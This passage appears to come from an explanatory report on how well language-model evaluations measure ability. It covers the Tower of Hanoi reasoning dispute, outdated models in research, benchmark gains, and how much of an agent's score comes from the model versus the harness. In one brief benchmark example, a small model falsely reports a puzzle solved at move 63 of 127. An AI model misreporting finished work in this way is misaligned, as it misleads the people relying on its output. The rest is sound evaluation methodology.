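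- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They analyzed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

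On small puzzles, the models did about as well without extended reasoning as with it, or better, while on medium-sized puzzles reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell almost to zero either way. In the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, reasoning models wrote out less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting a correct algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, did not help. Shojaee and colleagues called the puzzles a narrow slice of reasoning, but suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

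That same month, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the fault lay mainly in the test. For River Crossing puzzles with more than three pairs, the Apple team had used a boat that holds three people. Puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with that boat, yet the scoring program counted every answer to them as a failure. In Blocks World, the prompt required the shortest solution, although the checker accepted any valid one, and the shortest can be far harder to find.

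Lawsen blamed the Hanoi failures on the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the token limit. But the models' accuracy had collapsed at far fewer disks. An earlier version of Lawsen's calculation assumed that a model writes out the whole list again at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the figure but kept the conclusion, arguing that models cut their answers short before they have to. One Hanoi answer in a replication included the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

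Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admitted running too few trials for firm statistics. This shows that the models can produce the algorithm, but not that they can carry out its 32,767 steps. Programs for this famous puzzle also probably appear many times in their training data.

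### Which excuses survived?

If Tower of Hanoi answers failed because they were too long, a model that has to give only a few moves at a time should succeed. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, making ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Each request started from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to have trouble at four disks, and often moved disks back and forth legally without getting closer to the goal.

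Another possible explanation for the failure was that the model had to remember where the disks were. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a program that carried out each move, blocked illegal ones and reported the new position. Both models collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they also got stuck in loops. Each test was run only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the results don't support the memory explanation.

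The revised Apple paper dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. It added that on the eight-disk puzzle, which needs 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40, when the model still had plenty of room left for output. In a similar case in *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves on a seven-disk puzzle and then an illegal one. It made another 40 moves, and at move 63 of the 127 needed, its output stated that all the disks were in place.

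Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the random choice of words caused the failures. They set DeepSeek-R1 to choose the most probable token every time. It then failed the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved 18.2% of the time with random choice.

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, but they don't account for all the failures. The models Apple tested mostly failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved them with up to 100 pairs. The large puzzles were easy, though, because the boat held four. Two pairs can cross and one pair row back until everyone is over, which keeps all the actors with their own agents and takes only 197 crossings for 100 pairs. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It succeeded at three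 pairs, where the models Apple tested had mostly failed, and since that puzzle was solvable in both studies, this suggests a difference between the models.

### Many small errors

A sudden collapse in the score for whole puzzles doesn't require a sudden collapse in the model's reliability on each move. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of a perfect solution is then 0.99 multiplied by itself once for every move:

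| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Raju and Netrapalli found that this simple formula did not fit real errors well, because errors in one answer tend to be related. They proposed that small inaccuracies build up in the transformer's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When the accumulated error crosses a threshold, the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of plausible wrong directions. For a task of length c and with q equal to 2, it simplifies to:

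> accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

If the noise rate r stays at 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98% at 50 steps to 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

Tests of the formula used about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models. In the Hanoi task, the models had to give the first c moves for ten disks. The prompt contained a rule for finding each move, and the disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised answer would be useless. Accuracy fell with length much as the formula predicted. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked once the prompt prescribed a method, perhaps because the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. The good fit elsewhere supports the idea that errors accumulate. It is weaker evidence that the errors come from attention, since other sources of noise could produce similar curves.

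If small errors are the problem, then catching them early should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a harness that requests one Hanoi move at a time and provides only the information needed for that move. It keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, and throws out answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote picks the right one with probability:

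> pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When p is 0.99, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million with k = 3, and to about one in a hundred million with k = 4. Solving the puzzle with 20 disks requires 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of a perfect run is about 34% with k = 3 and 99% with k = 4. Meyerson and colleagues completed a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error, using fairly small models without extended reasoning.

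This result shows that systems built on language models can produce long Hanoi solutions. It doesn't show that a model could have planned the work by itself, because the researchers decided in advance what counted as a step. The Apple result still shows that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions without tools or error correction, but it is poor evidence of a fundamental barrier.

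Later models also differ in which tests they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests, while nearly half of Kimi K2 Thinking's attempts ended without a complete, readable answer. Yet only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth difficulty level of the Tower of Hanoi. Utsho and colleagues attribute the contrast between strong and weak models to "fundamental architectural differences", but the models also differ in size and training, and the study did not separate these causes.

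### Judging a class by an old model

Even perfect elicitation cannot make an outdated model represent its class. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collected cases in which researchers had made language technology seem less capable than it was. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had automatically altered a reading test called SQuAD in ways that misled many leading systems but not people. By 2019, newer systems had halved the error rate on the altered questions:

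| System | Year | Original test | Altered test A | Altered test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The scores are out of 100 and measure how closely each answer matches the correct one. Researchers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". The best system in 2019 still did much worse on the altered questions than on the originals, so the weakness was real, but the 2017 figures exaggerated it.

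Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. In that time, scores on the Winograd Schema, a test of common sense, rose from slightly below chance for BERT to 96% for DeBERTa. The two models have nearly identical architectures, so BERT's failure was very weak evidence against the architecture.

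People build an adversarial test set by writing questions and keeping only those that a particular model gets wrong. That model therefore scores zero on the set, and similar models will probably do badly too, however able they are. Such a set is useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores cannot show how often a model fails on ordinary questions.

Bowman accepts that hype is a problem too, but warns that exaggerating failures to discourage harmful uses can backfire. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say it doesn't work, even when they are right that it is biased.

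### How common is the problem?

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 studies, published from January 2022 to April 2026, that evaluate language models. It estimates that 52.5% of the audited abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Later abstracts did this more often than earlier ones.

A study of 12,668 papers measured how far the tested models were behind the best public model at the time of testing. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

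The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may also be more careful in other ways, so the true gap for the whole literature could lie between the two estimates.

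The audit also cannot show how many of the conclusions are wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models. They state that a study's distance from the best model does not measure its distance from the truth. A paper that tested an old model may have found a weakness that the newest one shares. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on, so readers often can't tell how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

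In a smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined the age of the models tested in 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which authors post before peer review. In 35 studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the tested models. Only three had clearly repeated any of their tests with a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety rather than at random, so these figures don't describe the field as a whole.

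Iacono distinguishes a model's age from "claim currency", which is how well a conclusion still holds after the technology has changed. The next release may make "large language models achieve 68%" false, while "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" will remain true. Findings about how far students trust a chatbot may outlast both the tested model and the next one. An old study therefore needs a new test mainly when someone cites it as evidence of what AI can or cannot do now.

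### How fast some failures disappeared

Three recent benchmarks show how quickly such statements can go out of date. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional.

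| Benchmark | Early result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |

The early figures come from the papers on the tests: *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). The later ARC scores are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

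In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Eighteen months later, another AI system built on a language model solved nearly all of them. The 3% score was an accurate measurement of o3, but o3 was a very poor guide to what such systems could do.

The table doesn't show why the scores rose. The later systems may have a different architecture, different training data, more time to reason and a better harness, and their developers don't publish enough to separate the effects of each. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks once the benchmarks became famous, which would make the scores a weaker guide to performance on other problems. We therefore can't infer from the table that the original architecture was adequate, or that an entirely new one was necessary.

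In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Because both scores come from the same model, the 29.7-point difference measures the effect of the setup. A critic who had seen only the lower score might have mistaken the remaining failures for limits of the model.

A steep rise on three benchmarks also doesn't mean that every failure will soon disappear. People are more likely to remember benchmarks where progress was dramatic than those where it stalled. On the Remote Labor Index, the best-scoring system in the table still fell short of a professional on 58.7% of the projects.

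### When is poor elicitation a fair excuse?

Defenders of a design can answer any failure by saying that the test didn't bring out the model's full ability, or that the next model will pass. These excuses must be specific enough to check, as Le Verrier's proposed planets were.

An explanation that blames poor elicitation should say what held the model back and what change would fix it. Several explanations in the Apple dispute did this. If answers were too long, shorter requests should have helped, but they did not. If random word choice was to blame, removing it should have helped, but doing so made DeepSeek-R1 slightly worse. Meyerson and colleagues found that correcting each step did help, as expected if small errors accumulate. Lawsen's objection to River Crossing could be checked without a new run, because the puzzles are mathematically impossible to solve.

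To test fairly whether a model would have succeeded with better help, the tester should keep its weights fixed and use new tasks. With the old tasks, the tester could adjust the prompt until the answers came out right. The tester should also check that the help doesn't contain the solution, by giving the same help to a much weaker model or to a simple program that follows the prompt literally. If either succeeds, the help may have supplied the solution. The design's supporters should state in advance how much improvement they expect, and how much money and computing time they may spend to get it.

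Further training is the hardest kind of help to judge, because it can teach a model a new ability as well as draw out one it already has. Training on a few dozen examples that only show the answer format is closer to drawing out an existing ability. If the model succeeds only after training on many thousands of solved problems, it probably lacked the ability before, but its success shows that the architecture can learn it.

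Each failed attempt should make the excuse less believable. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a hidden ability, and that a serious attempt would reveal it 60% of the time. After three failed attempts, the probability of a hidden ability is:

> (0.5 × 0.4³) / (0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5) = 0.06

That figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Three similar prompts from one team may all miss the same trick, so their failure should lower the probability much less. Attempts by rival teams with different methods, including people who would gain from a success, are closer to independent.

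People who say a newer model will succeed concede that the old one failed, so their claim needs a different test. They have to name the model or the kind of change they expect to work, the task, and a date by which to check. Deciding how many missed dates should make people give up on a design requires looking at its record over years. Until a newer model succeeds, a hospital choosing a system should judge the available ones by what they can do with the prompts, tools and staff the hospital has.

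## How much of an agent's failure comes from the model, and how much from the software around it?

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, for example by editing files, running programs and reading the results. It consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness, and a failure can come from either. An engineer who guesses wrong may spend months retraining the model when the harness was stopping its work too early, or rebuilding the harness when the model couldn't do the task.

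Changing one part of one agent only partly answers the question. GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup, which showed what the setup did for that model, but another model might have gained more or nothing at all. Researchers have to vary both the model and the setup to find out.

### Running every model in every harness

In a crossed experiment, researchers run every model in every harness on the same tasks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with five models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and resolving insurance denials in a web browser. They ran each combination with three seeds, which made 8,025 runs. They then split the scores into parts:

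> score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all harnesses lies above or below the overall average. The harness effect is how far a harness's average score across all models lies above or below the overall average. The interaction is the difference between a model-harness pair's actual average and the average these two effects predict. Run-to-run variation is the difference that remains when the same pair runs again with another seed. Squaring each part and adding up the squares gives its share of the variance, a standard measure of how widely scores differ.

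Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness (the software around the model) for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and run-to-run variation for 18%. The shares depended on the task. For questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. For workflows across many documents, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation accounted for 40% and the model for only 36%.

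These are shares of the differences between scores, not of the failures. A fault common to all five harnesses could lower every score without increasing the harness's share.

### When the pairing is at fault

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues crossed four harnesses with up to four models on six benchmarks. One benchmark, SWE-bench-45, consists of 45 problems in real software projects, and each agent attempted every problem four times. Two of the models and two of the harnesses gave these percentages of solved attempts:

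| | Codex CLI | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 62.8 | 46.7 |
| Average | 33.3 | 47.5 | 40.4 |

Suppose a company runs MiniMax in Codex CLI and wants to know why it fails 69% of the time. Switching the model to DeepSeek would raise its success rate by less than six points, while switching the harness to OpenCode would raise it by 32, so the company blames the harness. A second company runs DeepSeek in OpenCode, which fails 68% of the time. Switching the harness to Codex CLI would gain only four points, while switching the model to MiniMax would gain 31, so this company blames the model. But it already uses OpenCode, the harness that would give the first company its 32-point gain.

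Neither company can divide the blame between the model and the harness, because the effect of each depends on the other. The overall average is 40.4%. MiniMax's average is 6.3 points higher and OpenCode's is 7.1 points higher, which predicts 53.8% for the pair. The pair solved 62.8%, so the interaction is 9 points. In this small table, the interaction accounts for 48% of the variance, the harness for 29% and the model for 23%. With only 45 problems, chance could explain the gaps of four and six points, but it isn't a plausible explanation for gaps of more than 30 points.

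How well Codex CLI suits MiniMax also depends on the benchmark. On LOCA-Bench, a set of long planning tasks, MiniMax solved 87% of attempts in Codex CLI and 21% in OpenCode. Averaging over benchmarks can hide such reversals. In Codex CLI, the rate at which the model Kimi K2.7 ended its runs properly was 17.6 points lower than expected on SWE-bench-45 and 14.4 points higher than expected on LOCA-Bench. Over all six benchmarks, it deviated by only 0.1 points.

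One small addition to a harness can help some models far more than others. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten models in the same harness on chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code left by the last. Adding an outside check that flagged failed work and allowing one repair raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

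### Ranking models or ranking whole systems

Someone buying a complete agent can treat a good match between model and harness as part of the product, but someone comparing models has to treat it as a source of error, because the advantage may disappear in another harness. Hardy and colleagues separate these two purposes with generalizability theory, a method that Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972 for exams and other measurements of people.

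If an agent benchmark runs every model in the same harness, a model that happens to suit that harness has an advantage that adding more tasks will not remove. The benchmark has to use more harnesses. Similarly, if one teacher marks all the essays in a school, a pupil whose style happens to please that teacher will keep an advantage however many essays are set, so ranking the pupils by how well they write takes more markers.

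The theory starts with the object of measurement, which is whatever the tester wants to rank. If this is the model, the tester wants differences between models that would persist with other tasks and other harnesses. Reliability is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from such lasting differences, and ranges from 0 to 1. For t tasks, each run in h harnesses, the formula is:

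> reliability = M / (M + TM/t + MH/h + R/(t × h))

- M is the variance between models that lasts across tasks and harnesses.
- TM is the task-by-model variance, which arises because some models are better at particular tasks.
- MH is the model-by-harness variance, which comes from good and bad pairings.
- R is the residual, which covers luck and anything peculiar to one combination of task, model and harness.

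A harness that raises every model's score equally does not appear in the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Take M = 1, TM = 1, MH = 0.5 and R = 3.29. The last figure is π²/3, the variance that this kind of statistical model assigns to a single pass-or-fail result. With one harness and 100 tasks, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033), or 0.65. Other designs give:

| Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
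|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 0.87 |

Adding tasks reduces TM/t and R/(t × h) but not MH/h. With one harness, MH/h stays at 0.5 however many tasks the benchmark has, so the reliability can never exceed 1/1.5. Spreading the same 100 runs over four harnesses raises reliability far more than adding any number of tasks with one harness.

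If a tester is measuring the whole system, the differences between harnesses and pairings are part of what they want to measure. Suppose the variance between harnesses is 0.5 and the task-by-harness variance is 1. The lasting variance between systems is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the error with 100 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.29) / 100 = 0.053, which gives a reliability of 2 / 2.053, or 0.97. The same data can therefore be excellent for choosing a product but mediocre for comparing models.

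Hardy and colleagues found that, across nine public benchmarks, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed systems but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. The lowest figure was for Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites. An unlimited number of tasks would raise that figure only to 0.153, and would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than about 0.10 on any of the benchmarks.

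The exact figures for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between how two harnesses would rank the models was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The analysis also counts GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two models, so some of what it attributes to models comes from that setting rather than the weights.

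### Why the studies seem to disagree

Other experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how much the harness matters. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on professional work, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares scores across many agent benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also crossed three models with three harnesses, on 100 programming tasks.

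| Study | What it measured | Changing the model | Changing the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Gap between best and worst pass rate | 16.8 points | 4.9 and 7.2 points |
| Dan and colleagues | Share of all variance | 2.65% | 0.29% |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Gap between best and worst effect, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.451 | 0.087 |
| Wang and colleagues | Share of variance in average scores | 58% | 12% |
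| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Variance, in squared percentage points | 2.37 | 18.48 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. The harness's share was only 0.29% in the programming study by Dan and colleagues, compared with 12% in the medical study by Wang and colleagues. But in the programming study, 32% of the variance came from differences in task difficulty, and 65% was residual variation on single attempts. The medical study averaged over the tasks first, which removed the differences in difficulty and much of the residual variation. The two studies largely agree when only the model, the harness and their interaction are counted. Their shares are then about 80%, 9% and 11% in the programming study and 70%, 15% and 15% in the medical one.

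The programming study's results are closer to those of *Agents' Last Exam* than they first appear. In the programming study, the variance between models is about nine times the variance between harnesses. Because variance uses squared differences, typical differences between models were about three times as large as those between harnesses. Sun and colleagues also describe their model gap as roughly three times their harness gap.

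The gap between the best and worst results tends to grow with the number of things compared. Sun and colleagues compared 12 models in one harness, but only five harnesses for GPT-5.5 and three for Claude Opus 4.7. If models and harnesses varied equally, following a bell curve, the gap among 12 models would on average be 1.4 times the gap among five harnesses and 1.9 times the gap among three. Allowing for this reduces the ratio of the model gap to the harness gap from 3.4 to about 2.4 for GPT-5.5, and from 2.3 to about 1.2 for Claude. Their full results also list GPT-5.4 at 20.5% in the OpenClaw harness and 7.2% in Codex, but their comparison of models with harnesses leaves out this 13.3-point gap.

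An average harness effect can also be small because large effects on different models cancel out. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* estimates one effect for each model and one for each harness, without a term for their interaction. If a harness raised one model's score by 30 points and lowered another's by 30, such an analysis would show no effect. The small harness range is therefore good evidence that no harness in the study was much better for every model, but a particular model's score could still depend heavily on the harness.

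The result can depend even more on which models and harnesses are compared than on which statistic is used. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately picked three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard. Their harnesses ranged from a minimal one, which did not retry after errors, to a full one, which checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Given these choices, it is unsurprising that the variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the variance across models. They limit their claim to long tasks and comparable models, and say that the ratio is not universal.

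They also report that changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. Three of these reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts, so they may be due to chance. The improvement from the minimal to the full harness is more convincing because all three models gained between 8.5 and 13 points.

Such ratios are sensitive to which models are compared. On the medical study's questions about long patient histories, leaving out two models changed whether the harness or the model mattered more. The average variance between harnesses was 0.64 times that between models when Wang and colleagues included all five models, and 1.45 times when they included only their three main ones.

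The programming study's benchmark also limited how much difference a harness could make, because two of the three models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness. The third model, Inkling, solved 84.1% in a harness called Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. Of the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. For a buyer who expects to use Inkling on hard problems, these figures matter much more than the 0.29%.

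A harness can even handle so much of a task that the model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8. The scoring program also checked the form of the submission rather than whether the records were correct.

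The researchers then left these decisions to the model and compared the records with the correct ones. Eight models now scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1. Correcting only the scoring would have left the models tied, because the harness would still have made all the important decisions. So the original high scores were no evidence of whether the models could do the job themselves, and a failure of that harness would have been no better evidence.

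### What a crossed experiment leaves open

A harness effect shows that one harness did better than another, but not which of its many features made the difference. To separate some of these features, Wang and colleagues built a harness and ran an ablation, an experiment in which they switched off single features. Without summaries of earlier steps, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%. The full history had exceeded the model's input limit in 67 of 72 runs. Removing a displayed plan made no clear difference to that model's success rate, but reduced GPT-OSS-120B's from 18% to about zero.

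Those results explain failures in the experimental harness better than they explain the gaps between commercial ones. The experiment used a low input limit so that the harness would need to summarise the history. At the models' normal limits, the five ordinary harnesses did this in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarising can't explain most of the differences between them.

Researchers can't take a model apart as easily as the software around it. Replacing Grok 4.3 with GPT-5.5 changes the training data, the further training and probably the size and details of the architecture at once. Sun and colleagues attribute the differences between models to "reasoning and domain knowledge", but a gap in pass rates doesn't show that either is the cause. They also had a language model classify the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in one harness. The classifier attributed 31% to gaps in understanding or invented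 information and 47% to a poor or abandoned approach. These figures describe the mistakes of one configuration, but they don't show how the model's training or architecture led to them.

The training recipe may also cause some of the interaction. A model trained in a particular harness may do worse with tools that work differently. This would appear as a bad pairing in a crossed experiment, although different training might fix it without changing the harness.

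The model effect also cannot reveal a weakness that all the tested models share. If some feature of language models made them all fail the same tasks, they would score equally low on those tasks, and the model effect there would be zero.

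## How can a failure be traced to a choice in training or architecture?

To trace a failure to training or architecture, researchers have to train models themselves. They change one choice, such as the objective or the number of layers, keep everything else the same, and check whether the failure disappears. Because training involves chance, they should train each version with several random seeds. They should also tune each version separately, since a learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) that suits one design can make another perform worse.

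Comparing released models can't replace such matched runs, because released models differ in data, size, architecture and further training all at once, as did the models that Utsho and colleagues compared on puzzles. Adding more models to the comparison helps little.

What a matched experiment shows depends on what the researchers changed:

| Change | If the failure disappears | If the failure remains |
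|---|---|---|
| Seed only | This recipe and architecture can succeed, and chance decided the outcome | Something in the recipe or architecture probably favours the failure |
| Data, objective or input format | The architecture can learn the task, and the old recipe was at least partly responsible | This change to the recipe is not enough |
| Architecture | The old architecture made the task harder to learn with this recipe | This change to the architecture is not enough |

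A successful change in architecture doesn't show that the old architecture could never learn the task, because a better recipe might have worked too.

### Same recipe, different failures

Two models can share an architecture, data and settings, get the same test score, and still fail in different ways. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explained this by comparing training to solving equations with too many unknowns. The equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, and nothing in it favours 5 and 5 over 9 and 1. Similarly, many settings of a network's weights may do equally well on data like the training data, and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. They call such a process underspecified.

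To detect underspecification, researchers trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, and confirmed that the models did equally well on ordinary test data. They then ran stress tests, which probe a particular behaviour, such as accuracy on distorted images or on one group of patients. In every application they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from health records, models that did equally well on the ordinary data scored differently on the stress tests.

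D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures that come from a conflict between the training data and the real task. In an earlier study, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any model could do better on those images by using them. Training with another seed would probably not have helped, and the engineers would have had to change the data.

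Later studies found that the seed can determine whether a model learns a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, and the first successes appeared at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore have seen a sudden jump in performance and mistaken the size at which it occurred for the minimum needed to learn the task.

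In the same study, depth had a more consistent effect. Transformers with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made the models, although they added numbers of the trained lengths perfectly. This repeated failure is much better evidence of an architectural limit than a single failed run, at least for this recipe.

They found similar clusters in a real language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with its last attention layer and output layer reset at random, and trained them on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored almost zero because they had not learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The failure disappeared when the share rose above 20%, with all 80 copies scoring about 25%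 or better. It also disappeared in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, where every copy reached that level with the original 10%.

A few failed runs therefore rule out very little. If n independent runs all fail, the true success rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as:

> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 63% after three failures, 26% after ten and 4% after 80.

Researchers can sometimes also find what the unsuccessful models failed to learn. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with ten models of each size, trained from different random seeds. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, but some of the smaller ones never did. When a model did learn, the skill appeared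 suddenly, as parts of its attention mechanism began to focus on the relevant earlier tokens. The researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the skill appeared, and it could then do most of what the later version could.

This shows that the earlier version lacked the right attention patterns but already had most of everything else it needed. It does not show whether the architecture or the training recipe made those patterns hard to learn. To test this, Baherwani and colleagues used an artificial task in which each output depended on three of 16 inputs. A transformer learned the task slowly, in sudden steps, but learned it almost at once when the researchers built the right pattern into its attention. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines tokens without attention, was about ten times better than the transformer at learning the pattern. So on this task,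 the transformer's architecture made learning harder but not impossible. The researchers don't claim that MLP-Mixer has the same advantage on ordinary language.

### Why a small transformer could not multiply

Researchers can reach a very different diagnosis of a failure when they vary the training method as well as the model's size, as work on multiplication shows. Language models have long made mistakes when multiplying two four-digit numbers without tools or written working. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 such problems and their answers. It got under 1% of the products completely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct.

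They then trained the same architecture on the same problems in two other ways:

- With worked steps: The training examples at first included the intermediate sums. The researchers removed eight tokens of working after each pass through the data, until only the question and answer remained. The model then got every test product right without writing any steps.
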